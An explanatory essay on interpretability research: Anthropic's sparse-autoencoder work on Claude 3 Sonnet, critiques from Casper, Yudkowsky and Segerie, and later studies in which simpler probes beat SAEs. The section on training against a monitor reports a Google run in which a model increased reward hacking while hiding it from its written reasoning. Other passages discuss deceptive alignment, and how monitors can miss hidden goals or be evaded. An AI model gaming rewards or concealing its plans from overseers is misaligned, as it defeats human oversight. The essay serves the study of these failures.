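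The latents most active on a prompt are not necessarily the ones the model uses to produce its answer. The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it should complete with "Sacramento". When they switched off latents one at a time, the five with the greatest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are close to the steps a person would follow, and the example was among the paper's best evidence that latents can expose intermediate steps. But the Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Across this example and one other, the correlation between a latent's activity and its effect on the answer was 0.12. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked and reported that other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate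 steps at this layer.

A monitor for intentions would therefore need to trace the causes of a decision, not just detect which concepts are active. Templeton and colleagues agreed that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits that involve the safety-relevant latents, but they had no such circuits for deception. They proposed studying which latents activate when a user asks Claude about its goals, and which activate in a model trained to be a sleeper agent.

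### Gaps in the dictionaries

Enumerative safety requires a complete list of a model's features, and the paper contains direct evidence that its lists were incomplete. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London and tens of streets in many areas, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. The team tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of working latents. For an SAE with 12 million working latents, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. Researchers should expect to need about a billion working latents for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

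This rule makes hidden goals harder to find, because a dictionary would tend to leave out a goal that a model acts on only in rare circumstances. The training data for these SAEs also contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so the SAEs might have captured little of a mechanism that operates only in such conversations. Many latents did respond correctly to images, which were also absent from the training data, and this gave the team one reason to hope that the lack of conversations was not fatal.

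A model may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. The researchers' example was New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Similarly, a dangerous plan might consist of several concepts that each look harmless, and an inspector who checked each latent separately would miss the plan.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. Finding all the features in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had taken, which they called untenable. They also named problems that more computing power would not solve. They suspected that models spread some features across several layers, in which case an SAE for one layer captures only part of them. As with the one-layer model, they also had no way to check that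 the latents matched the model's own computations.

The paper stated that it had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

### Reception in mid-2024

Anthropic announced the result as "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". It suggested that developers might use the method to monitor AI systems for deception, or as a "test set for safety" that finds problems after training has removed every visible sign of them. Anthropic also cautioned that having a latent for sycophantic praise did not mean that Claude would be sycophantic, "merely that it could be", and that the company had yet to show that the safety-relevant latents could make models safer.

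Chris Olah, one of the field's leading researchers, told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", according to a comment on *EIS XIII*. A year earlier, he had called superposition the "real fear" for the safety program, so the statement shows a real change in his outlook. But he was talking about a single obstacle, and he gave no probability that the program as a whole would succeed. In July, Anthropic published Olah's note "The Next Five Hurdles", about the problems that came next.

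Other accounts were less cautious. Axios's *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that programs like ChatGPT might some day be much easier to understand and control. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024) compared the method to a CAT scan, although nobody had yet used it to audit a model for hidden goals. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the AI safety organization Palisade Research, wrote in an explainer that the paper opened the way to applying similar methods to larger frontier models.

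Casper had published ten predictions about the paper on May 5, more than two weeks before it appeared. Manifold's prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them with their probabilities. Casper gave at least 80% to each of three predictions: people would look at activating texts and find them coherent, the researchers would steer the model with hand-picked latents, and they would demonstrate some useful type of task. All three came true. The other seven each got 25% or less, and none came true. Most of these concerned practical uses, and several required SAEs to beat existing methods. They included finding and fixing a harmful behavior (25% if the SAE's training data contained examples of it, 5% if not), detecting unusual inputs (15%) and making arbitrary edits to a model's behavior (5%).

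In *EIS XIII*, Casper praised the "brilliant experiments" but wrote that the paper had fallen short of expectations, with a score of −0.74. This is the number of predictions that came true, 3, minus the sum of the ten probabilities, 3.74. If the ten outcomes were independent, the number that came true would typically vary by about one in either direction, so a shortfall of 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

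Casper's more substantial objection was that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples without comparing SAEs to other ways of finding or fixing problems. Casper thought SAEs could still prove useful, but was beginning to suspect that "safety washing", or research that makes a company look safety-minded, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. The objection about practical use held up for at least a year. The prediction market on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten things by May 26, 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, resolved to "no".

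Commenters disagreed about how much to blame Anthropic for exaggerated claims. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Casper thought the way Anthropic presented its research had contributed to such misconceptions. Others answered that Anthropic had been clear about the limits and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. One commenter also defended the paper's focus on scale, arguing that it was important to know whether the method worked on large models and that independent researchers could not run that experiment.

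Another commenter wrote that using enumerative safety to test for deceptive alignment would probably require far better methods and more exact findings to yield "more than a bit or two of evidence". A clean result worth one bit would halve the odds that a model has a hidden goal, lowering a 10% chance to 5.3%, and a result worth two bits would lower it to 2.7%. Such a result would be useful but far from a guarantee, and the 2024 paper did not yet offer an inspection that could produce one.

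*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post of June 2024, welcomed the paper but warned that naming latents after the texts that activate them most gives "a false sense of security". The post argued that most of the time when the bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The same would apply to a latent labeled "deception". *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argued that listing all features and checking whether each is safe may not be a good strategy if models are not built from features that each have a single meaning.

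Outside researchers could soon run the missing comparisons themselves. In June 2024, OpenAI released SAEs for its small GPT-2 model and a viewer for an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for its openly available Gemma 2 models.

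## Why alignment pessimists were not reassured

Some critics had objections that would apply even to a much better tool, so better comparisons could not settle them. In *AGI ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed reasons to expect that an AI system far more capable than people would kill everyone. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through 20 possible uses of interpretability that Neel Nanda had listed and rejected most of them. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

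Segerie called interpretability research "commendable" but objected mainly that other work, especially on coordination between developers and governments, would reduce the risk more. Yudkowsky thinks developers are not on course to align such a system by any method. He wrote that he would accept a system without proof of safety if it could carry out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

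Yudkowsky and Segerie both wrote before *Towards Monosemanticity*. The results of 2023 and 2024 weakened two of Yudkowsky's claims: that nobody had any idea what was going on inside large models, and that their concepts were probably "incredibly alien". Many of the latents that researchers examined in Claude 3 Sonnet matched concepts that people recognize at once. However, Yudkowsky also wanted to know whether a system "was planning how to kill us or not", which a list of concepts does not show. His other arguments, and Segerie's, depend less on how readable models are.

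### Finding a harmful plan without knowing how to prevent it

Yudkowsky argued that even if an interpretability tool worked perfectly and showed that a model was planning to kill people, the model's developers would still not know how to build an equally capable model without such a plan. He argued that if Google DeepMind refused to run the model, Facebook's AI laboratory would build a similar one and destroy the world two years later. The 2025 book describes interpretability researchers as heroes, but adds that seeing an AI's bad thoughts does not enable anyone to design an AI without them.

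The argument assumes that a warning does not provide a remedy and that competitors will not stop. Segerie quotes two other researchers in support. Rohin Shah had pointed out that if an audit finds nothing wrong with a safe model, the developer could have skipped the audit, and if it finds a deadly flaw, someone else may still release a similar model. Charlie Steiner had added that a developer who retrains a model after a failure, without understanding what went wrong, will probably get the same result.

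*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents the more hopeful side. Olah saw audits as a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot, because a developer who finds that a model has learned something dangerous can discard the model and try again. According to the post, this could help a good deal as long as the model is not trying to deceive the tools.

How much it helps to replace a flagged model depends on why that model had a hidden goal. Suppose a developer uses the imaginary tool that finds 80% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm, discards every flagged model, and trains another until one passes. If each training run carries a separate 10% risk of a hidden goal, the model that passes has a 2.2% risk. But the risk may instead lie in the training method, with a 10% chance that the method produces a hidden goal every time and a 90% chance that it never does. A bad method will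 eventually produce a model that passes, after five attempts on average, because the tool misses one hidden goal in five. The released model therefore still has a 10% risk. The tool helps in this case only if repeated alarms persuade the developer to stop or to change the method.

A warning can justify stopping, and it may also persuade others to stop. Nanda's list included the idea that examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive would make it easier to coordinate a slowdown. Segerie replied that there are other ways to show that a model is deceptive, and more direct ways to coordinate. In a comment on Segerie's post, Evan Hubinger, who later led the sleeper agent experiment, argued that good safety evaluations would probably require interpretability, and that evaluations might become the main tool for governing AI. If regulators made release conditional on such evaluations, competitors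 would also have to heed a warning, but whether regulators will do so is a political question.

The other premise is also weaker if a tool can diagnose a problem. A Google DeepMind researcher who commented on the post suggested using interpretability after a dangerous incident to find out whether the model had been deceptive, had exploited a badly specified objective or had not known a relevant fact. These causes call for different remedies. Knowing the cause does not guarantee a remedy, but it gives developers a more specific next step than "try again".

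### Training against a monitor

Developers may be tempted to train away harmful plans by penalizing the model whenever a monitor detects one. Hubinger hoped for something similar, writing that interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want. Yudkowsky had already objected to this idea: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

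For a monitor that never raises a false alarm, the reason follows from a simple product:

P(alarm) = P(harmful plan) × P(detected | harmful plan)

Penalizing alarms during training can lower the alarm rate either by making harmful plans rarer or by making the monitor miss more of them. If alarms fall from 10% of cases to 1%, harmful plans could be ten times rarer, or they could be as common as before while a monitor that used to catch all of them now misses nine in ten.

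In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The error occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on a new model, and the data are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

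Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

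If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of its frequency, one can estimate what happened for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by the 61% drop in hacking-related terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. Reading the reasoning was still useful, since a monitor that caught every mentioned hack would have found 64% of all hacks at the end, down from 89% at the start.

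The experiment did not involve activations, so its percentages are weak evidence of what would happen if developers trained a model against an interpretability tool. A model can sometimes take a shortcut without writing about it, but it cannot do so deliberately without representing the shortcut somewhere in its activations, so hiding a plan from a tool that reads activations may be harder. But such a tool does not read everything. A linear probe, for example, checks one direction, and training could move the same information to another. One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that whether developers have trained reasoning against oversight may matter more than whether the model reasons in words or internally. If so, Google's result is a reason to worry about training pressure in general, though it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect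 on activations.

The result also counts against Segerie's recommendation to monitor written reasoning as a much easier alternative to probing a model's internals. Segerie put the chance that dangerous plans would have to pass through readable text at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Hubinger doubted this alternative in 2023, suggesting that training a model not to write about deception might simply make it better at hiding its deception. But Segerie also wanted developers to take active steps to keep reasoning readable, and Google's accident shows why they would need to.

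The usual reply to Yudkowsky's argument is to hold some tools out of training and use them only to check the finished model. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the ability to monitor reasoning "very fragile" and urged developers not to do anything that would destroy it.

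Keeping an interpretability tool out of training removes the direct pressure that Yudkowsky described, but a developer who retrains until a model passes the tool's checks is still selecting for models that pass, whether or not they are safe. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty applied throughout training, but it grows with each retry. The Google DeepMind commenter also pointed out that Segerie's version of the objection was not specific to interpretability, since any technique for building aligned models can produce a model that has only learned to satisfy the technique.

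### Plans that appear late or have no dangerous part

Inspecting a model can only reveal problems it already has, and Yudkowsky argued that many problems will first appear when a system is already dangerous. For example, a model cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it expects to succeed, so researchers who study weaker models may never observe this decision. He also expected the problem of models changing their behavior to look aligned to arise in highly capable systems. If nothing else is known, he reasoned, one should guess that this problem falls about midway in the order in which problems appear, so half of all the problems will appear only after models have begun to deceive their examiners.

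Segerie quotes Hubinger's related point that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception. It might have concluded only that obeying is a good strategy while an overseer is present. Hubinger compared it to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Someone who could read the model's current thoughts perfectly would find no plan to seize power, because the model would not form one until it saw an opportunity.

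In a 2025 interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used human evolution to make the case to a general audience. He said that an AI that mostly does what its developers want during training might not do so at all if it became smarter. *AGI Ruin* explains the analogy. Natural selection favored reproduction, and for a long time human behavior served that end fairly well. Then people developed technology, including contraception, and their behavior soon served it much less well. An observer who had studied early humans closely might not have predicted this.

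Researchers can try to make such problems appear earlier by building model organisms. Yudkowsky grants that this would help, but only if researchers foresee all the important problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in much more capable systems. He thought this sounded "possibly kinda hard". Another reply, from Nanda's list, is that researchers could inspect a model repeatedly during training and catch a bad tendency before the model can hide it. This would work best if capabilities grow gradually. Yudkowsky expects them to jump, breaking many safeguards at about the same time, so much of the disagreement is about how abrupt progress will be.

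Segerie's main target was enumerative safety, the plan to check every feature for danger. Segerie called it "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is not good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognize guns, just as knowing which atoms a substance contains is little help in judging whether it is poisonous. Segerie thought the danger lay in broad abilities such as hacking and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Situational awareness might consist of features for the date, the place and the user's needs. Each of these is harmless, and removing them would make the model less useful.

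Some of what produces a behavior may lie outside the model. Segerie's example is a system that follows the rule "consult a recipe book and do what it says". Someone who inspects the system will find only the rule, but what the system does depends on the book. Similarly, an AI agent's behavior can depend on the web pages it reads or on its own notes.

Templeton and colleagues later made some of the same points, and thought that researchers would probably need to understand circuits as well. Segerie had already considered circuits, and regarded studying them as the same program "stated in terms of circuits rather than features". That seems to underrate circuits, since one that leads from "the user cannot check this" to a false answer would be much more informative than either feature alone. But tracing circuits would not help with plans the model has not yet formed or instructions it has not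 yet read.

A different reply is that partial evidence still changes how likely a model is to be judged safe. One commenter on Segerie's post suggested that if checking every feature guaranteed safety, checking a random 95% of them would give roughly a 95% guarantee, depending on one's prior beliefs. The commenter meant this only as an illustration and doubted that anyone could properly check even one feature.

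The figure also holds only if a single feature is enough to reveal the problem. If an inspector could recognize a plan only by seeing all ten of its parts, and each part had an independent 95% chance of being on the list, the inspector would have the complete set about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Dictionaries also tend to leave out rare concepts, so the missing features are not a random sample. A partial inspection therefore provides some evidence, but less than the share of features covered would suggest.

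### Whether understanding can keep pace with capability

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible, but that people lacked the time to solve it and could not learn from failures that would be fatal. He wrote that with a textbook from 100 years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He estimated that within two years of one organization becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. On this view, interpretability matters only if it matures before dangerous systems arrive.

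Segerie gave several reasons for pessimism. Hubinger had divided progress in interpretability into eight levels, of which only the last two would help against deception. Segerie estimated in 2023 that the field had reached level two and already had negative results at level four. One of the field's best-known successes was an analysis of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, chooses between two names when it completes a sentence. The analysis explained why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", but not why it was considering those two names. In another project, researchers revised their explanation of one mechanism in a two-layer model four times, and it still accounted for only 86% of the model's performance on their measure.

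Another commenter tried to estimate the length of a full explanation of a model. Human concepts might make the explanation 1,000 times shorter than the model, but for a model with a trillion parameters it would still be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The commenter thought that mechanistic interpretability would have to come close to a full explanation to be useful, whereas methods that study a model's behavior or its broad internal patterns could help while explaining much less.

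Segerie also complained that interpretability usually explains what researchers have already discovered by other means. They observed "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data, before anyone explained it mechanistically. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words in its images, and two months later Google's Imagen could, without anyone having studied the problem by examining a model's internals. Worse, Segerie argued, interpretability can speed up the technology it is supposed to catch up with, as when the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism by which language models continue patterns from earlier in a text, contributed to improved network designs.

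Progress in the following months was faster than this account suggests, as researchers extended dictionary learning from a one-layer model to a commercial one. But they had scaled up a method for finding features rather than detecting deception, and commercial models improved over the same period. In reply to Segerie, one commenter compared interpretability to early research on electricity, whose uses nobody could have listed in advance. Christopher Potts similarly argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products, and that doubting theories in general is a bad bet in the long term.

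These replies reasonably defend basic research, but they do not answer the argument about deadlines. Electricity took many decades to become useful. Yudkowsky agrees that people could work out how to align AI if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither. Olah had hoped that AI systems might automate much of the work, in which case better models would also speed up understanding. Segerie thought such automation could be harmful and preferred to slow AI development until people are ready to align it.

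### What would change the pessimists' minds

Yudkowsky has said he would be satisfied by "justifiable cause to believe" that a system powerful enough to prevent others from building a dangerous AI will not kill literally everyone, whatever method provides it. *AGI Ruin* names no finding about a weaker model that would make him more optimistic. A general way to verify a model's inner properties presumably would, since the essay states that no such method exists, but his arguments about training against monitors and about problems that appear late would remain. A new dictionary of features, however complete, gives someone who accepts those arguments little reason to become much more hopeful.

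Segerie made claims that are easier to test, and asked readers for counterexamples to the complaint that interpretability only explains known phenomena. Segerie wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would probably have done so through ordinary prompting, not interpretability alone. The clearest counterexample would be a team that discovered an unknown hidden goal by examining a model's internals, then confirmed it from the model's behavior. A single such case would refute the complaint, but it would not show how many other goals the team had missed.

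Segerie's broadest claim is that whenever someone wants to do something with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". Researchers can test this claim task by task, by comparing an interpretability tool with a simpler method on the same problem.

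## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods, 2024–2025

From mid-2024, researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on the same tasks, the kind of test needed to evaluate Segerie's claim. The simpler methods usually did better. Because of these results and evidence of how much information SAEs lose, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research in March 2025.

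### Reconstruction error as lost training compute

An SAE's copy of an activation is not exact, so a model predicts text less accurately when researchers substitute the copies for its activations. They often report the cost as a share of the possible damage that the SAE avoids, as Bricken and colleagues did for their one-layer model:

share recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace them.

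OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) considered this kind of score misleading, since even a very poor SAE scores well when the baseline is a model with its residual stream removed. They instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and found that it was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

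Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a loss of 2, that deleting its activations raises the loss to 12, and that each tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.18:

| Training compute | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.18 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 2.36 | 96.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.54 | 94.6% |

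On these numbers, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute would still "recover" almost 95%.

The 10% figure measures the quality of predictions, not the share of GPT-4's concepts that the SAE contains. It depends on an estimate of how loss falls with compute, and it covers only one layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires an SAE at each one, and the errors may accumulate. Still, the result supports the worry from the December 2023 dialogue that an SAE can score well while losing whatever makes a model more capable than older ones.

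Larger SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately, but Gao and colleagues could fit the error curves better by assuming a minimum error that extra latents would not remove. One possible reason is that activations contain some structure other than sparse features. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) addresses the error by adapting the language model to its SAE rather than the reverse. The drawback for verification is that a developer who inspects the adapted model learns less about the original one.

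### Feature absorption

Even an SAE that reconstructs an activation perfectly can give a misleading account of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a fault they named feature absorption, in which a latent that seems to track a general concept stays off in some cases where the concept is present, because a more specific latent activates instead.

Their main example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent seems to respond to words that start with S. As a classifier for these words, it has an F1 score of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A latent for "short" activates instead, and its direction points partly toward "starts with S". When the researchers removed that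 part of the direction, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation for "short" is a + b. An SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

| Dictionary | Latents active on "short" | Sum of their strengths |
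|---|---|---|
| One latent along a, one along b | 2 | 2 |
| One latent along a, one along a + b | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second incurs a smaller penalty, so training favors it. The encoder only has to switch the first latent off for "short". An encoder row of a − b does this because it gives 0 for "short" and 1 for other words that start with S.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding when both were present. The team then tested hundreds of SAEs for language models and found absorption in every one. It was more common in SAEs with more latents, a problem for researchers who had hoped to find rare concepts by making SAEs larger.

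The researchers warned that the fault they found with first letters matters for safety when people need a latent to track something like deceptive behavior completely. A latent labeled "deception" might respond to most lies but not, for example, to lies about test results, if the dictionary has a separate latent for those. Someone who checked the label by reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly would not notice the gap.

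### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

On March 26, 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deceptive alignment, they should already let researchers do something new. They chose the task of deciding from a model's activations whether a user is asking for something harmful, because success on it is clearly measurable.

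The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different datasets. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the test set used styles of jailbreak absent from the training set. The team also added harmless tasks that involve harmful-looking text, such as counting its words, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming vocabulary.

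The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it can use every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The researchers thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to do so.

| Probe | Training data | Out-of-distribution data |
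|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Single SAE latent | Could not fit the data | Much worse than the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Fitted the data | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions | About 0.001 below the dense probe | 0.048 below the dense probe |

The last row bears most directly on what the SAE loses, because this probe could use the whole reconstruction rather than only a few latents. It ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in roughly 1 pair out of 20, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a probe on the original activations, a drop of 0.048 in AUROC. The team took this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. The evidence is not conclusive, because they trained the probe only on the original distribution, and a different probe might have extracted more from the same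 reconstructions.

Part of the problem was that DeepMind had trained the SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chat model's own replies. Templeton and colleagues had raised a similar concern about the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which were trained without any conversations. Fine-tuning DeepMind's SAEs on chat data closed about half the performance gap between them and the dense probe.

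The team could not determine what caused the rest. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have helped. The SAEs may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. The team guessed that several of these explanations applied.

The DeepMind team called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. They were persuaded by other teams' negative results and by the fact that the few clear successes mostly came from narrow or contrived settings. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It decided to keep SAEs as one tool among several and turn to other work, including studying model organisms of deception. This was an early step in a wider change of strategy at DeepMind.

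### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or deciding whether one statement follows from another, and tested probes mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team also coauthored this paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

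The group tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods, and called the test the "quiver of arrows". For each task, the researchers trained five standard kinds of probe, chose the best one on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. Using separate data to choose the probe matters because adding a method can never lower the highest test score, so choosing by test score could make even a useless method seem to help.

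With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had half expected this, since an SAE discards some information and an ordinary probe has enough examples to learn from. They had more hope for four difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples |
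| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Changed inputs | Test examples altered, for instance by translation, on eight tasks |

The SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of the conditions. In the last two, validation data would have been a poor guide to test performance, so the group compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. Logistic regression did better on the altered inputs.

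A latent can respond to a narrower range of text than its label suggests. One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. Templeton's team had found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent worked across languages, but researchers cannot assume that other latents do. A monitor for a dangerous topic might also miss mentions in other languages.

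The group also tried to explain why Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. Anthropic's SAE probes combined information from every token in a prompt, not just the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they worked harder on the alternative.

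### Steering and unlearning

SAEs also did poorly at steering models, or changing what they do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts taken from lists of SAE labels for Gemma 2 models. For steering, another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score heavily penalized a failure on any of these.

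| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Templeton and colleagues had tried "difference in means", a subtraction method, with only one or two examples per concept. With 144 examples, it beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering the model toward them. SAEs steered better than linear probes, so the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily good for producing it.

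The last two rows suggest that poor labels on the latents caused much of the trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose a latent, the SAE came close to the best methods. But anyone with such examples can also train a linear probe, and choosing the latent this way did not improve steering.

Eoin Farrell and colleagues had tested SAEs for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell's team found that holding the relevant latents at fixed values removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than existing methods did.

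Most of these studies used Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection of SAEs, so a weakness specific to that collection could have affected several results. Kantamneni's group reduced this concern by repeating its core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from a different team.

### Replies in defense of SAEs

Nanda had argued that a complete and crisp decomposition into understandable concepts should have done better in DeepMind's experiment. Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAE latents to remove bias from classifiers, objected that the experiment did not really test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize better, because a classifier built from a few understandable concepts need not be the most robust. On this view, the results should lower expectations of interpretability in general, not just of SAEs. Nanda replied that the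 gap counted against SAEs in either case, whether they had failed to learn the concept of "harmful intent" or it was not a true concept.

Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. For example, if a classifier predicts occupations partly from gender, a person can look through the latents it relies on and switch off those related to gender, without data that separates gender from occupation. Marks expected this to matter for alignment, because it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its user believes. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words worked well in the occupation example, which made it a less impressive demonstration.

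A second defense is that SAEs were tested on the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks such as probing and steering, where the researcher starts with a concept, rather than from using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Nanda largely agreed that SAEs were most useful for discovery and generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether this justified making them the center of the field.

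Both probing studies include small discoveries made with SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harmfulness. They removed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which also helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs.

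Kantamneni's group found an SAE latent that responded to ungrammatical English. It often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and it was frequently right. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels the group sampled, and on those sentences the latent was much more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed the mislabeling. But Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs had made such discoveries much easier, and that the method using an ordinary probe might fail if the flaw was only the second or third most important pattern.

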